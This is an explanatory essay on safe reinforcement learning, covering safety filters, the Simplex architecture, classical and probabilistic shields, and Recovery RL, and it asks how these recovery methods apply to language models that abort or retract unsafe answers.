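# What Safe Reinforcement Learning Recovery Policies Teach About Aborting Unsafe Language Generation

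## Background: switching to a safe fallback

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid certain outcomes, such as collisions, often while it is still learning. One family of methods gives the agent two behaviours. A *task policy* pursues the goal without regard to safety. When the agent comes close to one of these outcomes, a *recovery policy*, or *fallback*, takes over and tries to bring it to safety or keep it there.

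Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now have something similar. Developers have trained some of them to *abort* a harmful answer, which means to stop before completing it. Some models then *restart* by discarding the whole partial answer and generating a new one. Others make a *retraction*, deleting only the harmful part and continuing from the text before it. These methods resemble a robot's fallback closely enough that the older theory might apply to them, depending on the details.

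### Decisions, rewards and constraints

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that assigns a number to each action in each state, and a distribution over starting states. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition in a review of how developers train language models on human feedback. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns a probability to every action in each state. The agent's usual goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less.

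For a small wheeled robot in a corridor, the state is its position, heading and speed, and the actions are steering and braking commands. The transitions follow physics, with some uncertainty about how well the tyres grip, and the reward is progress towards the far door. Nothing so far forbids hitting the wall. A designer could subtract some reward for each collision, but a crash that saved enough time would still increase the total reward. A *constraint* forbids collisions however much reward they would bring. In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) make the same distinction for systems that deal with people. They put what people value in the objective and treat people's critical needs as constraints that must hold at all times.

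There are two common ways to write a constraint. One attaches a cost to bad events and sets a budget for it. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, define a constrained Markov decision process as the search for the most rewarding policy among those that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi_j \quad\text{for every } j,$$

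where $c_j$ is the $j$-th cost and $\xi_j$ its budget. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) starts from the same form with a single safety cost. The expectation matters here, because it makes the budget a limit on an average. If a crash costs 1 and ends the run, and there is no discounting, a budget of 0.01 lets the robot crash in one run out of a hundred.

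The other way to write the constraint is to name a set of forbidden states, the *failure set*, which the system must never enter. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of safe control for robots, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) distinguish two kinds of guarantee. A robust guarantee keeps the system out of the failure set for every disturbance within stated bounds, while a probabilistic guarantee allows failure with some small probability. They accept a probabilistic guarantee for a robot vacuum cleaner but distrust it for cars, where the rarest situations can be the ones that matter most. However the constraint is written, a *violation* is any event that it forbids.

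A system can be outside the failure set now and still be bound to enter it. Suppose the robot is heading straight for the wall at 2 metres per second, with no room to turn, and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs $v^2/2b = 2$ metres to stop, so at 1.5 metres from the wall it will crash whatever it does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car is still in the *constraint set*, the states that break no rule now, but it has left the *safe set*, the states from which the system can keep obeying the rules forever.

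### Monitor, fallback and switching rule

Control engineers handle this with a *safety filter*, a layer between the task policy and the machine. It has three parts. The *monitor* scores how close the system is to a violation, usually by checking the action that the task policy proposes. The fallback supplies an alternative. The switching rule, which control engineers also call the intervention scheme, determines which action the machine carries out. Written for a state $s$, a proposed action $a$, a monitor score $\Delta$ and a recovery policy $\pi_{\text{rec}}$, the simplest rule is

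$$\phi(s,a)=\begin{cases}a & \text{if } \Delta(s,a)\ge 0,\\ \pi_{\text{rec}}(s) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the corridor robot, the fallback is full braking, and the monitor checks whether the robot could still stop short of the wall after one more step of the task policy. The monitor can simulate the braking from the next state or look up a precomputed score of how near to failure the best available behaviour would come. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that pick the permitted action closest to the proposed one instead of switching to the fallback. These filters give smoother motion, whereas a plain switch can make a machine jerk back and forth when the task policy keeps steering it toward the boundary.

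Hsu and colleagues prove in general that a filter built to their definitions keeps the system out of the failure set for all time, whatever the task policy does. For the plain switch, the argument is short. Suppose the robot starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe. The monitor passes a proposed action only if it leads to another such state. If the action fails the check, the fallback acts instead, and its action also leads to a state from which it can keep the robot safe. Either way, the robot starts the next step with a working fallback, so the same argument applies again. The fallback may never run, because the filter only has to keep it available.

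This argument holds even if the task policy is untrained or hostile. It depends on the starting state, on a monitor that blocks every action from which the fallback could not recover, on a fallback that works, and on a correct model of how the world responds. Engineers call the conditions under which a system should function safely its *operational design domain*. For example, a monitor designed for dry concrete is outside its domain on ice, where it will allow actions that it should block.

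A guarantee of this kind is also easy to meet with a useless machine. A robot that never moves will never hit a wall, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may be dissatisfied with it. Most of the engineering effort goes into finding a safe set large enough for the machine to do its job.

### Backup controllers before machine learning

The best-known early version of the scheme is the Simplex architecture. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) present it in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* as a remedy for factories keeping outdated control software because an upgrade might halt the plant. In one of their anecdotes, a line manager refuses an improvement that had worked in a pilot plant because the last code change had stopped the process and cost thousands of dollars.

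Running several copies of the software and taking a majority vote does not solve this. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the vote cancels the improvement, and if they upgrade a majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead pairs a new, possibly faulty controller, which runs the plant, with a trusted safety unit that can hold the plant in a safe operating state. Sha and colleagues divide the plant's states into operational states, mishap states (damage or injury) and hazardous states, which are neither. The safety margin is the distance from normal operation to the nearest mishap. When states are discrete, the margin is the number of hazardous states the system must pass through on the way, as with a childproof cap that must be pushed down before it turns. A count of states would suit text better, because text has no physical distance.

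Sha later summarized the idea as "using simplicity to control complexity", the title of a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains it with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting routine that they can prove correct and a fast, complicated one that they cannot. They run the fast one under a timer, allow it only to rearrange the list, and check its output. If the output is late or wrong, they discard it and use the slow routine, so they always get a sorted list and usually get it quickly.

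A flight computer may be unable to tell whether a single command is correct, and the aircraft responds to the command at once. Sha's solution is to accept the command if the resulting state would still lie within the region that the simple controller can stabilise, and reject it otherwise. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of flight that the secondary controller could handle.

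The switch has to come a little early because a controller acts only at intervals. A common approach, described in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin that depends on how fast the state can change and how long a timestep lasts. If the corridor robot moves at a steady 2 metres per second and checks every tenth of a second, it covers 0.2 metres between checks. It needs 2 metres to stop, so it should brake 2.2 metres from the wall.

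The task controller can also be a person. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

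In more recent work, a neural network takes the pilot's role. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) pairs an untrusted learning-based controller with a simple safe one and notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system. Reinforcement learning methods differ mainly in how they obtain the monitor and the fallback. A *shield* computes its interventions from a model of the environment, while *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) learns both parts from data.

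### Text generation as a decision process

A language model generates text in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a menu that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts at 32,000 to 128,000 entries, and the software draws one. This already is a policy. The state is the prompt $x$ together with the *prefix*, the part of the answer generated so far; the action is the next token $y_t$; and the transition appends that token to the text:

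$$s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=y_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=(x,y_1,\dots,y_t).$$

The Markov assumption holds trivially because the state contains the whole history. A special token ends the answer. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), this token leads to an absorbing state, which the process never leaves, and the reward for the whole answer arrives only at that last step.

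Three training methods recur in work on aborting unsafe generation. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability that the model assigns to the tokens of example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. In reinforcement learning with a critic, the model generates answers, which are then scored. The critic is a learned estimate of the reward still to come, and training raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than the critic predicted.

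Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to break into a neighbour's house, and the model has written three sentences of a harmful answer, in which it agrees to help, names the tools and describes the first step. The state is the request plus those three sentences. The task policy is ordinary generation, which would presumably go on to describe the second step. A fallback might end the answer there, add a refusal, or discard the three sentences and start over. The monitor could be a separate program that scores the text so far, or an ability the model itself learned in training.

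A language model is in some respects easier to control than the robot. Appending a token always has the same, known effect, whereas a robot's tyres can slip. The model can also stop immediately at any step by choosing the token that ends the answer. However, the constraint is harder to define. A wall's position can be given as coordinates, but Chen and colleagues consider constraints on harmful text too complex and context-dependent to specify easily by hand, and propose learning them from labelled examples. The basic process also has no action that removes a token. If the constraint forbids any harmful passage in the answer, then a prefix that contains one is in the failure set and stays there, whatever the model writes next. A developer who wants the model to do more than stop has to add an action, such as a special reset token that discards the answer.

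The known transition covers only the text. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to get a bowl seems harmless, but the child could put a metal bowl in the microwave. To predict that, a monitor needs a model of the child as well as of the text. For agents, which are language models that act through tools such as web browsers, the decision process directly includes the outside world. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) treats a whole sequence of tokens as one action and defines failure by the action's outcome, such as a bank balance below the user's cost of living. It also points out that refusing to act can be dangerous. If an agent steers a car towards an obstacle at high speed and then refuses to continue, the car will crash.

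### The question for text

Full braking protects the corridor robot because it brings the robot to a state where it can safely remain. It works only if the monitor triggers the brakes while there is still room to stop, and the filter intercepts a bad command before it reaches the wheels. For a language model, the counterpart of a command reaching the wheels is *release*, the moment text reaches a reader or an action takes effect outside the system. If the software holds the answer back until it is complete, the three sentences about the neighbour's house are like the output of the fast sorting routine, and discarding them only delays the answer. If each sentence appears on the screen as the model generates it, those three have already been released, and the case is closer to that of the aircraft.

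## Shields: safety from a known model

The corridor robot brakes in time because an engineer calculated its stopping distance from one formula. When a rule involves timing or other agents move in the same space, the last safe moment to act is much harder to find by hand. A shield computes it from a formal statement of the rule and a model of the environment, and lists the permitted actions for every situation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) took the idea from work on correcting ordinary control systems and applied it to learning agents.

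### Building a classical shield

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres enter each second when the inflow valve is open, and none when it is closed. Up to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must hold each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent opens and closes the valve and tries to save energy. The heater's energy consumption depends on the water level in a way the designers do not know, so the agent has to learn it.

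The designer first expresses the rule as a *safety automaton*, a machine that reads the events of each second and moves between a finite number of states. If the events break the rule, it moves to an error state. In practice, the designer writes formulas in temporal logic, such as $G(\textit{level}>0)$, "the level is above zero at all times", and software translates them into the automaton. The tank's automaton must track the valve's position and how recently it changed.

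A second automaton, the *abstraction*, describes how the environment can behave. It can be coarse. The tank's abstraction covers the water level and the ranges of inflow and outflow, and leaves out the heater and all probabilities. But it must include everything the real tank can do.

Software then combines the two automata into a *safety game* between the environment and the controller. Each state $g$ of the game pairs a state of the rule with a state of the abstraction. In each round, the environment picks any observation $l$ that the abstraction permits, the controller picks an action $a$, and the game moves to $\delta(g,l,a)$. The controller wins if the game never reaches the error state. The tank's game has 602 states. To solve it, the software starts with the set $F$ of all states that break no rule and repeatedly removes those in which the environment can leave the controller without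 a good reply:

$$W_0=F,\qquad W_{i+1}=\{g\in W_i:\ \text{for every } l \text{ there is an } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a)\in W_i\}.$$

When a pass removes no more states, the remaining states form the *winning region* $W$, the game's version of the safe set. The shield permits an action exactly when it leads to a state in $W$.

Once the tank's valve opens, it has to stay open for three seconds, and up to 6 litres can enter in that time while nothing flows out. From 93 litres the level reaches at most 99, but from 94 it could reach 100 and overflow, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Once the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. Starting from 4 litres, at least 1 remains, but starting from 3 the tank could run dry, so the shield forbids closing the valve when the level is below 4.

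### Listing safe actions or overwriting a chosen one

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. The learning algorithm must be able to restrict its choice to that list. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe. This works even with a finished policy that nobody can retrain. Recent papers call the two versions pre-shields and post-shields.

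Neither version needs a designated fallback like the simple controller in Simplex, because the shield can use any action that stays in the winning region. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. In one of their grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the best route.

A post-posed shield has to stay on after training, because the agent may never learn to avoid the actions that the shield replaces. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues extended their work on the computer game Snake in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and found that most policies trained with a shield behaved less safely once it was removed than policies trained without one.

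### The guarantee and its conditions

Suppose the abstraction covers everything the real environment can do, the system starts in the winning region, and the shield checks every action. Then no run breaks the rule, during training or afterwards, however badly the agent chooses, and the agent always has a permitted action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove both claims using the general argument for safety filters, with the winning region as the safe set.

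The guarantee no longer holds if the real environment does something the abstraction excludes. A burst pipe that drained 5 litres a second would empty the tank whatever the shield did. Such events count as wins for the controller in the game, because no controller could prepare for behaviour outside its model.

The second guarantee is *minimal interference*. The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction and with events so far, the action would create a chance of violation that no later choice could remove. Later papers call such a shield *maximally permissive*. If a policy already obeys the rule in every case, the shield never blocks its actions. Because the shield relies on the abstraction, it will still block actions that are harmless in reality if the abstraction is crude.

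In the experiments, computing a shield took at most about two seconds for the grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. The researchers knew the dynamics of these simulators, which is the case the theorem covers.

### Accepting a small chance of violation

Requiring absolute safety can restrict an agent too much when the environment is random. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in a small grid with slippery cells and a pit. Without a shield, its probability of falling into the pit was 12.5%. A classical shield reduced this to zero but allowed only 2% of the agent's actions. A classical shield has no setting for acceptable risk, so it would be just as restrictive for a designer willing to accept a 20% risk.

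The obvious remedy is to compute a risk for each action and block only the worst. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, take the risk $r(a)$ to be the probability of a violation if the agent takes action $a$ and then plays as safely as possible. Their shield permits $a$ when

$$\delta\cdot r(a)\le \min_{a'} r(a'),$$

where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an action can carry up to twice the risk of the safest alternative, and with $\delta=1$ only the safest actions pass. The safest action always passes, so the agent never gets stuck. A fixed cap on risk could block everything in a bad situation. The TempestPy software library, which Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present, does use a fixed cap, and permits the least risky actions when none meets it.

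Könighofer and colleagues compute these risks while the program runs, looking a limited number of steps ahead. In two-player Snake with a horizon of 15 steps, the shielded agent won about 96% of games and never lost through a collision, while the unshielded agent won about 54%. Looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. An earlier shield for a similar setting, which covered every situation in advance, took about six hours to compute for a horizon of 10. According to the 2022 extension, the method has two drawbacks. The calculation may not finish before the next decision, so the agent must be able to wait, and just past the horizon there may be a position in which every option is dangerous.

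Even with an unlimited horizon, this rule does not bound the total risk. Heck and colleagues show why with an example of two consecutive decisions followed by a final step. At each decision, a risky action causes a violation with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves on, while a safe action always moves on. The final step carries an unavoidable 0.1 risk of violation. A policy that always chooses the safe action therefore has a total risk of 0.1. Taking one risky action raises the total to $1-0.9^2=0.19$, and taking two raises it to $1-0.9^3=0.271$.

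Suppose the designer will accept a total failure probability of 0.2 over two decisions. At each one, the risky action has $r=0.19$ and the safe one has 0.1, a ratio of 1.9. With $\delta=0.5$, the shield permits the risky action both times, and the total reaches 0.271. A $\delta$ strict enough to block the action blocks it both times, although taking it once would have been acceptable. A fixed cap of 0.2 on $r$ also permits it both times, because 0.19 is under the cap. Each $r$ is calculated as if the agent will play safely from then on, but the next check lets it take another risk. With ten such decisions, a policy that took every permitted risk would fail 69% of the time.

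### Why no shield can be both safe and maximally permissive

In that example, a shield with memory could permit the second risk only if the agent had declined the first. Heck and colleagues prove that memory is not enough in general. They call a shield safe if it brings every policy's probability of violation within the limit, and maximally permissive if it leaves unchanged every policy that already meets the limit. Classical shields are both when the limit is zero, but for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a five-state environment in which no shield is both.

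Their proof is easy to restate for the corridor robot. Suppose the corridor forks, and a fair coin flip determines whether the robot goes left or right. Each branch has a safe exit and a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The designer accepts a crash probability of 0.5.

| Choice on the left | Choice on the right | Probability of a crash | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| exit | exit | 0 | yes |
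| shortcut | exit | 0.5 | yes |
| exit | shortcut | 0.5 | yes |
| shortcut | shortcut | 1 | no |

Suppose the last policy runs under a shield and the robot goes left. If the shield blocks the shortcut there, it must also block it for the policy that takes the shortcut on the left and the exit on the right, because the two policies have behaved identically so far and the shield has no other information. But the second policy is within the limit, so the shield is not maximally permissive.

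If the shield permits the shortcut on the left, it has to block the one on the right, or the robot will crash every time. But it then also blocks the policy that takes the exit on the left and the shortcut on the right, which is within the limit too. Either way, the shield interferes with an acceptable policy.

The limit applies across all possible runs, but a shield observes only the run that happens. Whether the left shortcut is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done on the right. A limit of zero removes this problem because every branch must then be safe by itself.

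### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore needs an assumption about the branches it does not observe. The *optimistic* shield of Heck and colleagues assumes the safest possible behaviour there. It keeps a running total of *incurred risk*. At each step, it adds the amount by which the agent's choice raises the lowest achievable risk, multiplied by the probability of having reached that step. It permits choices as long as the total is no more than $\nu-V_{\min}$, where $\nu$ is the limit and $V_{\min}$ is the risk of the safest policy from the start.

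This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but its only safety guarantee is that some acceptable policy could have made the choices observed so far. At the fork, the shortcut on the left adds $0.5\times 1=0.5$ to the total, which is just within the limit, so the shield permits it. The shield also permits the shortcut on the right by the same calculation, and a robot that always takes the shortcut crashes every time.

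The *pessimistic* shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour in the other branches. It adds up how much safer the agent has been than the worst possible policy, and permits a risky choice only once this total reaches $V_{\max}-\nu$, where $V_{\max}$ is the worst policy's risk. This guarantees that every policy stays within the limit, but it also blocks many acceptable policies, and at the fork it permits only the exits.

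In the two-decision example, these assumptions lead to opposite results. Let the limit be 0.2 again, and suppose the agent tosses a coin to choose between the risky and the safe action at the first decision. The optimistic shield permits this because the incurred risk is 0.045, within the allowance of 0.1. The pessimistic shield blocks it because the safety credit is only 0.0405, and the shield requires 0.071.

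*Saturated* shields fall between these two. They guarantee the limit, and permitting any additional policy would break it. At the fork, one saturated shield permits the left shortcut and always blocks the right one. Another permits the left shortcut up to 30% of the time and the right one up to 70%. There are infinitely many saturated shields, and none is more permissive than all the others, so the designer has to decide where the agent may take risks.

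Heck and colleagues approximate a saturated shield, since they have no algorithm that produces one outright. They start from the classical shield, go through a log of the agent's past choices, and add each choice to the permitted set if the worst policy that the enlarged shield would allow still meets the limit. The order matters, because a useless choice added early can use up the allowed risk and keep out a later one. A second version builds the log as the agent runs and updates the shield between runs. Updating it during a run would break the guarantee, because at the fork the shield would add the left shortcut if the agent went left and the right shortcut if it went right.

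They tested the shields on the slippery grid, a battery-management task and two drone-delivery grids. The table gives the results at a limit of 0.2 for agents that pursue reward and ignore safety. The per-action shield is a variant of the $\delta$ rule that compares risks by their difference instead of their ratio.

| Environment | Risk without a shield | Actions the classical shield allows | Per-action shield: risk, actions allowed | Shield built from a log: risk, actions allowed |
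|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery grid | 0.125 | 2% | 0.125, 74% | 0.125, 97% |
| Battery | 0.479 | 77% | 0.479, 100% | 0.097, 91% |
| Drone, smaller | 0.240 | 21% | 0.240, 100% | 0.200, 66% |
| Drone, larger | 0.912 | 16% | 0.139, 92% | 0.200, 74% |

In the battery task and the smaller drone grid, the per-action shield blocked no actions and failed to meet the limit. In the larger drone grid, it allowed more actions at lower risk than the log-built shield, though nothing guaranteed this in advance. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the per-action rule.

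Shields often had to take history into account. In the smaller drone grid, a shield built from logs allowed 66% of actions when it used history, but 24% when it considered only the current state. The extra computation was modest. Even the slowest shield handled about 700 checks a second, and memory use stayed under 500 megabytes.

### Making the agent declare its risk

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that their shield is "sound and optimal", meaning that it admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the two results differ in what information the agent has to give the shield.

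Here the agent proposes an action, as in Heck and colleagues' setting, but it also assigns a *violation budget* to each possible next state. This budget is the probability of violation the agent may still use up from that state. Each budget must be at least the smallest risk achievable from its state, and the average over the possible next states cannot exceed the current budget. In the fork example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5 and lets it take only the left shortcut. Taking both shortcuts would require a budget of 1 on each side, which the shield blocks before the robot reaches the fork.

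So the agent reveals its plans for the other branch, information that an ordinary shield lacks. The agent also chooses how to divide the risk, so the designer no longer has to. But this gives up one attraction of a post-posed shield, which is that it can be added to any existing policy. A policy that outputs only actions would need an extra component to choose its budgets.

### Uncertain and unknown models

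Everything so far assumes that the designer has a correct model. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues relax this by giving the shield a set of possible transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each state and action. An imagined adversary picks the worst member of the set, and the budget rule becomes

$$\sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}P(s')\,v(s')\ \le\ y,$$

where $y$ is the current budget and $v(s')$ the budget for next state $s'$. When the agent randomises, the rule applies to the average over its choices.

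To build the sets, the researchers sample each action many times in a simulator, count where it leads, and put a confidence interval around each transition probability. If all the intervals contain the true values, the shield is safe in the real environment. With 100 states and 4 actions there can be 40,000 transitions, so to reach 95% confidence that every interval is correct, the simplest calculation allows each one an error probability of about one in a million. Samples alone also cannot show that a transition is impossible, so the researchers assume either that they know which transitions are possible or that every possible transition has some minimum probability.

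They compared this robust shield with one that treats the estimated probabilities as exact, in media-streaming, grid-world and Pacman tasks. The exact-estimate shield often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The robust shield met the level throughout, earned less at first, and approached the performance of a shield with the true model as data accumulated. In one Pacman task with too little data, no robust shield could satisfy the limit. Each safety estimate used only 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so these experiments could easily miss a small excess of violations, and the assurance of safety comes mainly from the proof.

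*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no model or simulator data. Its software builds an automaton from the agent's own experience during training, merges situations that seem to behave alike, and recomputes the shield as the automaton grows. Merging lets the shield block an action that resembles an earlier mistake. The shield treats an action with no record as safe, because otherwise the agent could never explore.

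The agent therefore has to make some mistakes before the shield can prevent others. In a racing simulator, the method cut training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77%. In a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot, it cut them only from about 7,000 to 5,600. The final controller there was safe in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% without the shield. The classical guarantee holds only if the learned automaton covers everything the real system can do.

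Pranger and Könighofer consider the model the main remaining obstacle to using shields, now that software can handle the rest. Building a model takes expertise in specialised modelling languages and judgement about what to leave out. Their tool also has to list every state, which restricts it to small problems. The largest environment in Heck and colleagues' experiments has about 87,000 states, while a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can produce over a billion two-token prefixes. When nobody can model a task this way, the risk of each action can instead be estimated directly from examples of failure, as in Recovery RL.

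## Learned recovery zones

Thananjeyan and colleagues introduce Recovery RL, which estimates from recorded failures how likely an action is to lead to a violation and trains a recovery policy to take over when the estimate gets too high. The method needs only labels that show when a violation has happened. When their robot takes milk out of a fridge, for example, it is easy to see that a carton has fallen over, even though how it slides and tips is hard to model. Recovery RL can work directly from camera images, whereas a shield would need a model of everything in the picture. However, the method does not guarantee that its estimates are right.

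### Learning risk from recorded failures

Before the agent attempted its task, the researchers collected recorded steps to begin training. Each step has a state, an action, the next state and a label $c$, which is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The recordings need not show the task. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and drove it into the nearest obstacle. In the object extraction task, a gripper has to lift a red block from among other blocks without toppling any. The researchers guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements once it was close. Only 363 of the 20,000 steps they recorded this way contained a violation.

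The recordings serve to train the *safety critic*, a neural network that takes a state and an action and estimates the risk of a future violation. Its estimates should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t)=c_t+(1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big].$$

If the current state violates the constraint, the risk is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the risk is the average risk one step later, multiplied by a discount $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ between 0 and 1. Training compares the network's estimate for a recorded step with the value this rule gives and reduces the squared difference. At first, only the steps just before a crash get high estimates. Those then raise the estimates for earlier steps, so a single label at the end of a recording gradually affects the estimates for the actions that led to it. To guard against underestimates, the software trains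 two critics and uses the higher estimate.

The *recovery zone* is the set of all state-action pairs that score above a risk threshold $\varepsilon$. At each step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent carries it out unless the pair falls in the zone:

$$a_t=\begin{cases}a_t^{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t^{\text{task}})\le\varepsilon,\\ a_t^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

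This rule is the plain switch of a safety filter, with the critic as its monitor. The expectation in the critic's equation depends on the agent's later behavior, and Recovery RL computes it for the *composite policy*, which combines the task and recovery policies using this rule. The critic and both policies keep training while the agent works.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tried two kinds of recovery policy. The model-free policy is a network trained to output the action with the lowest critic score. The model-based policy learns to predict the next state. It simulates many sequences of 5 to 15 actions, adds up the critic scores along each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest total.

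### How far ahead the critic looks

Suppose a violation is certain in $n$ steps. The equation multiplies by the discount once per step, so the score now is $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,n}$. With a discount of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.3, the agent switches 11 steps ahead, because $0.9^{11}\approx0.31$ is above the threshold and $0.9^{12}\approx0.28$ is below it. In general, the switch comes at the largest whole number $n$ below

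$$\frac{\ln\varepsilon}{\ln\gamma_{\text{risk}}}.$$

The corridor robot moves at 2 metres per second and makes a decision every tenth of a second. If its critic has learned from recordings in which the robot drove straight into the wall, a switch 11 steps ahead happens 2.2 metres from the wall, where the robot has to start braking. With a discount of 0.8, the switch comes only 5 steps ahead, 1 metre from the wall, and the robot crashes because it needs 2 metres to stop.

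The researchers tuned the discount to between 0.5 and 0.85 and the threshold to between 0.05 and 0.35, depending on the task. By the formula, these pairs give only 2 to 8 steps of warning. A higher discount would give earlier warning, but plots of the critic for the navigation tasks showed that too high a discount made the risk "bleed" across the whole map, so safe and unsafe positions were hard to tell apart.

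The discount also keeps the score from being quite a probability. A score of about 0.31 can come from a certain violation 11 steps away or from a 35% chance of one at the next step. The threshold limits the actual chance of a violation only when the discount is 1.

The problem is much worse for text if each token counts as a step. For a 1,000-token answer that is certain to turn harmful at the end, a discount of 0.9 gives a critic score of about $10^{-46}$ at the start. Reaching a threshold of 0.3 there requires a discount of at least $0.3^{1/1000}\approx0.9988$, far above anything in the robot experiments. Scoring the text less often helps. If the monitor runs once per sentence and the answer has 40 sentences, a discount of 0.971 is enough.

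### What the experiments found

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL in six simulated domains, with ten random seeds each. Three were two-dimensional navigation tasks, one was a maze that the agent saw only as images, and two were object extraction tasks, one with a second arm moving in and out of the workspace. They also ran three seeds on a da Vinci surgical research robot, which had to use an overhead camera to bring its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles.

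The main measure in Recovery RL is the number of successes divided by the number of violations over the whole of training, with 1 added to each count to avoid dividing by zero. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation and 3 times on the robot. The robot comparison included only two other methods, one of which ignored the constraint.

Agents with very different results can have the same ratio. An agent with 99 successes and 9 violations scores 10, and so does an agent with 9 successes and no violations. But the separate counts mostly support the headline result. The competing methods tended to succeed about as often as Recovery RL but with many more violations. The exception was object extraction with the moving arm, where Recovery RL succeeded less often than the best alternative.

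The comparison is also fairer than most because nearly all the competing methods received the same critic, pretrained on the same recordings. They used it to train a single policy for both reward and safety, so the experiments test fairly directly whether splitting the two goals between two policies helps.

The kind of recovery policy made little difference in the navigation tasks but a large one in object extraction, where only the model-based version clearly beat the other methods. The researchers suggest that planning compensates for errors in the critic. This is plausible because a model-free policy follows the critic's score even when it is wrong, while a planner adds up scores over several predicted states, so one bad estimate has less effect.

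*TAIL-Safe* (2026), which adds a safety monitor to robots that learn by imitation, gives more direct evidence that a critic can be too poor to guide recovery. Its recovery controller follows the slope of the critic's score towards safety. When the critic was trained on sparse failure labels, its score was so flat that the controller recovered from only 20% of 200 unsafe starting states. After the researchers limited how abruptly the score could change and made it steeper at the edge of the safe set, the controller recovered from all 200, in two steps on average. A critic may therefore be good enough to detect unsafe states while giving almost no indication of how to get out of them.

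A table in the supplement to the Recovery RL paper gives the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Domain | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze seen as images | 72% | 58% |
| Object extraction, moving arm | 55% | 27% |
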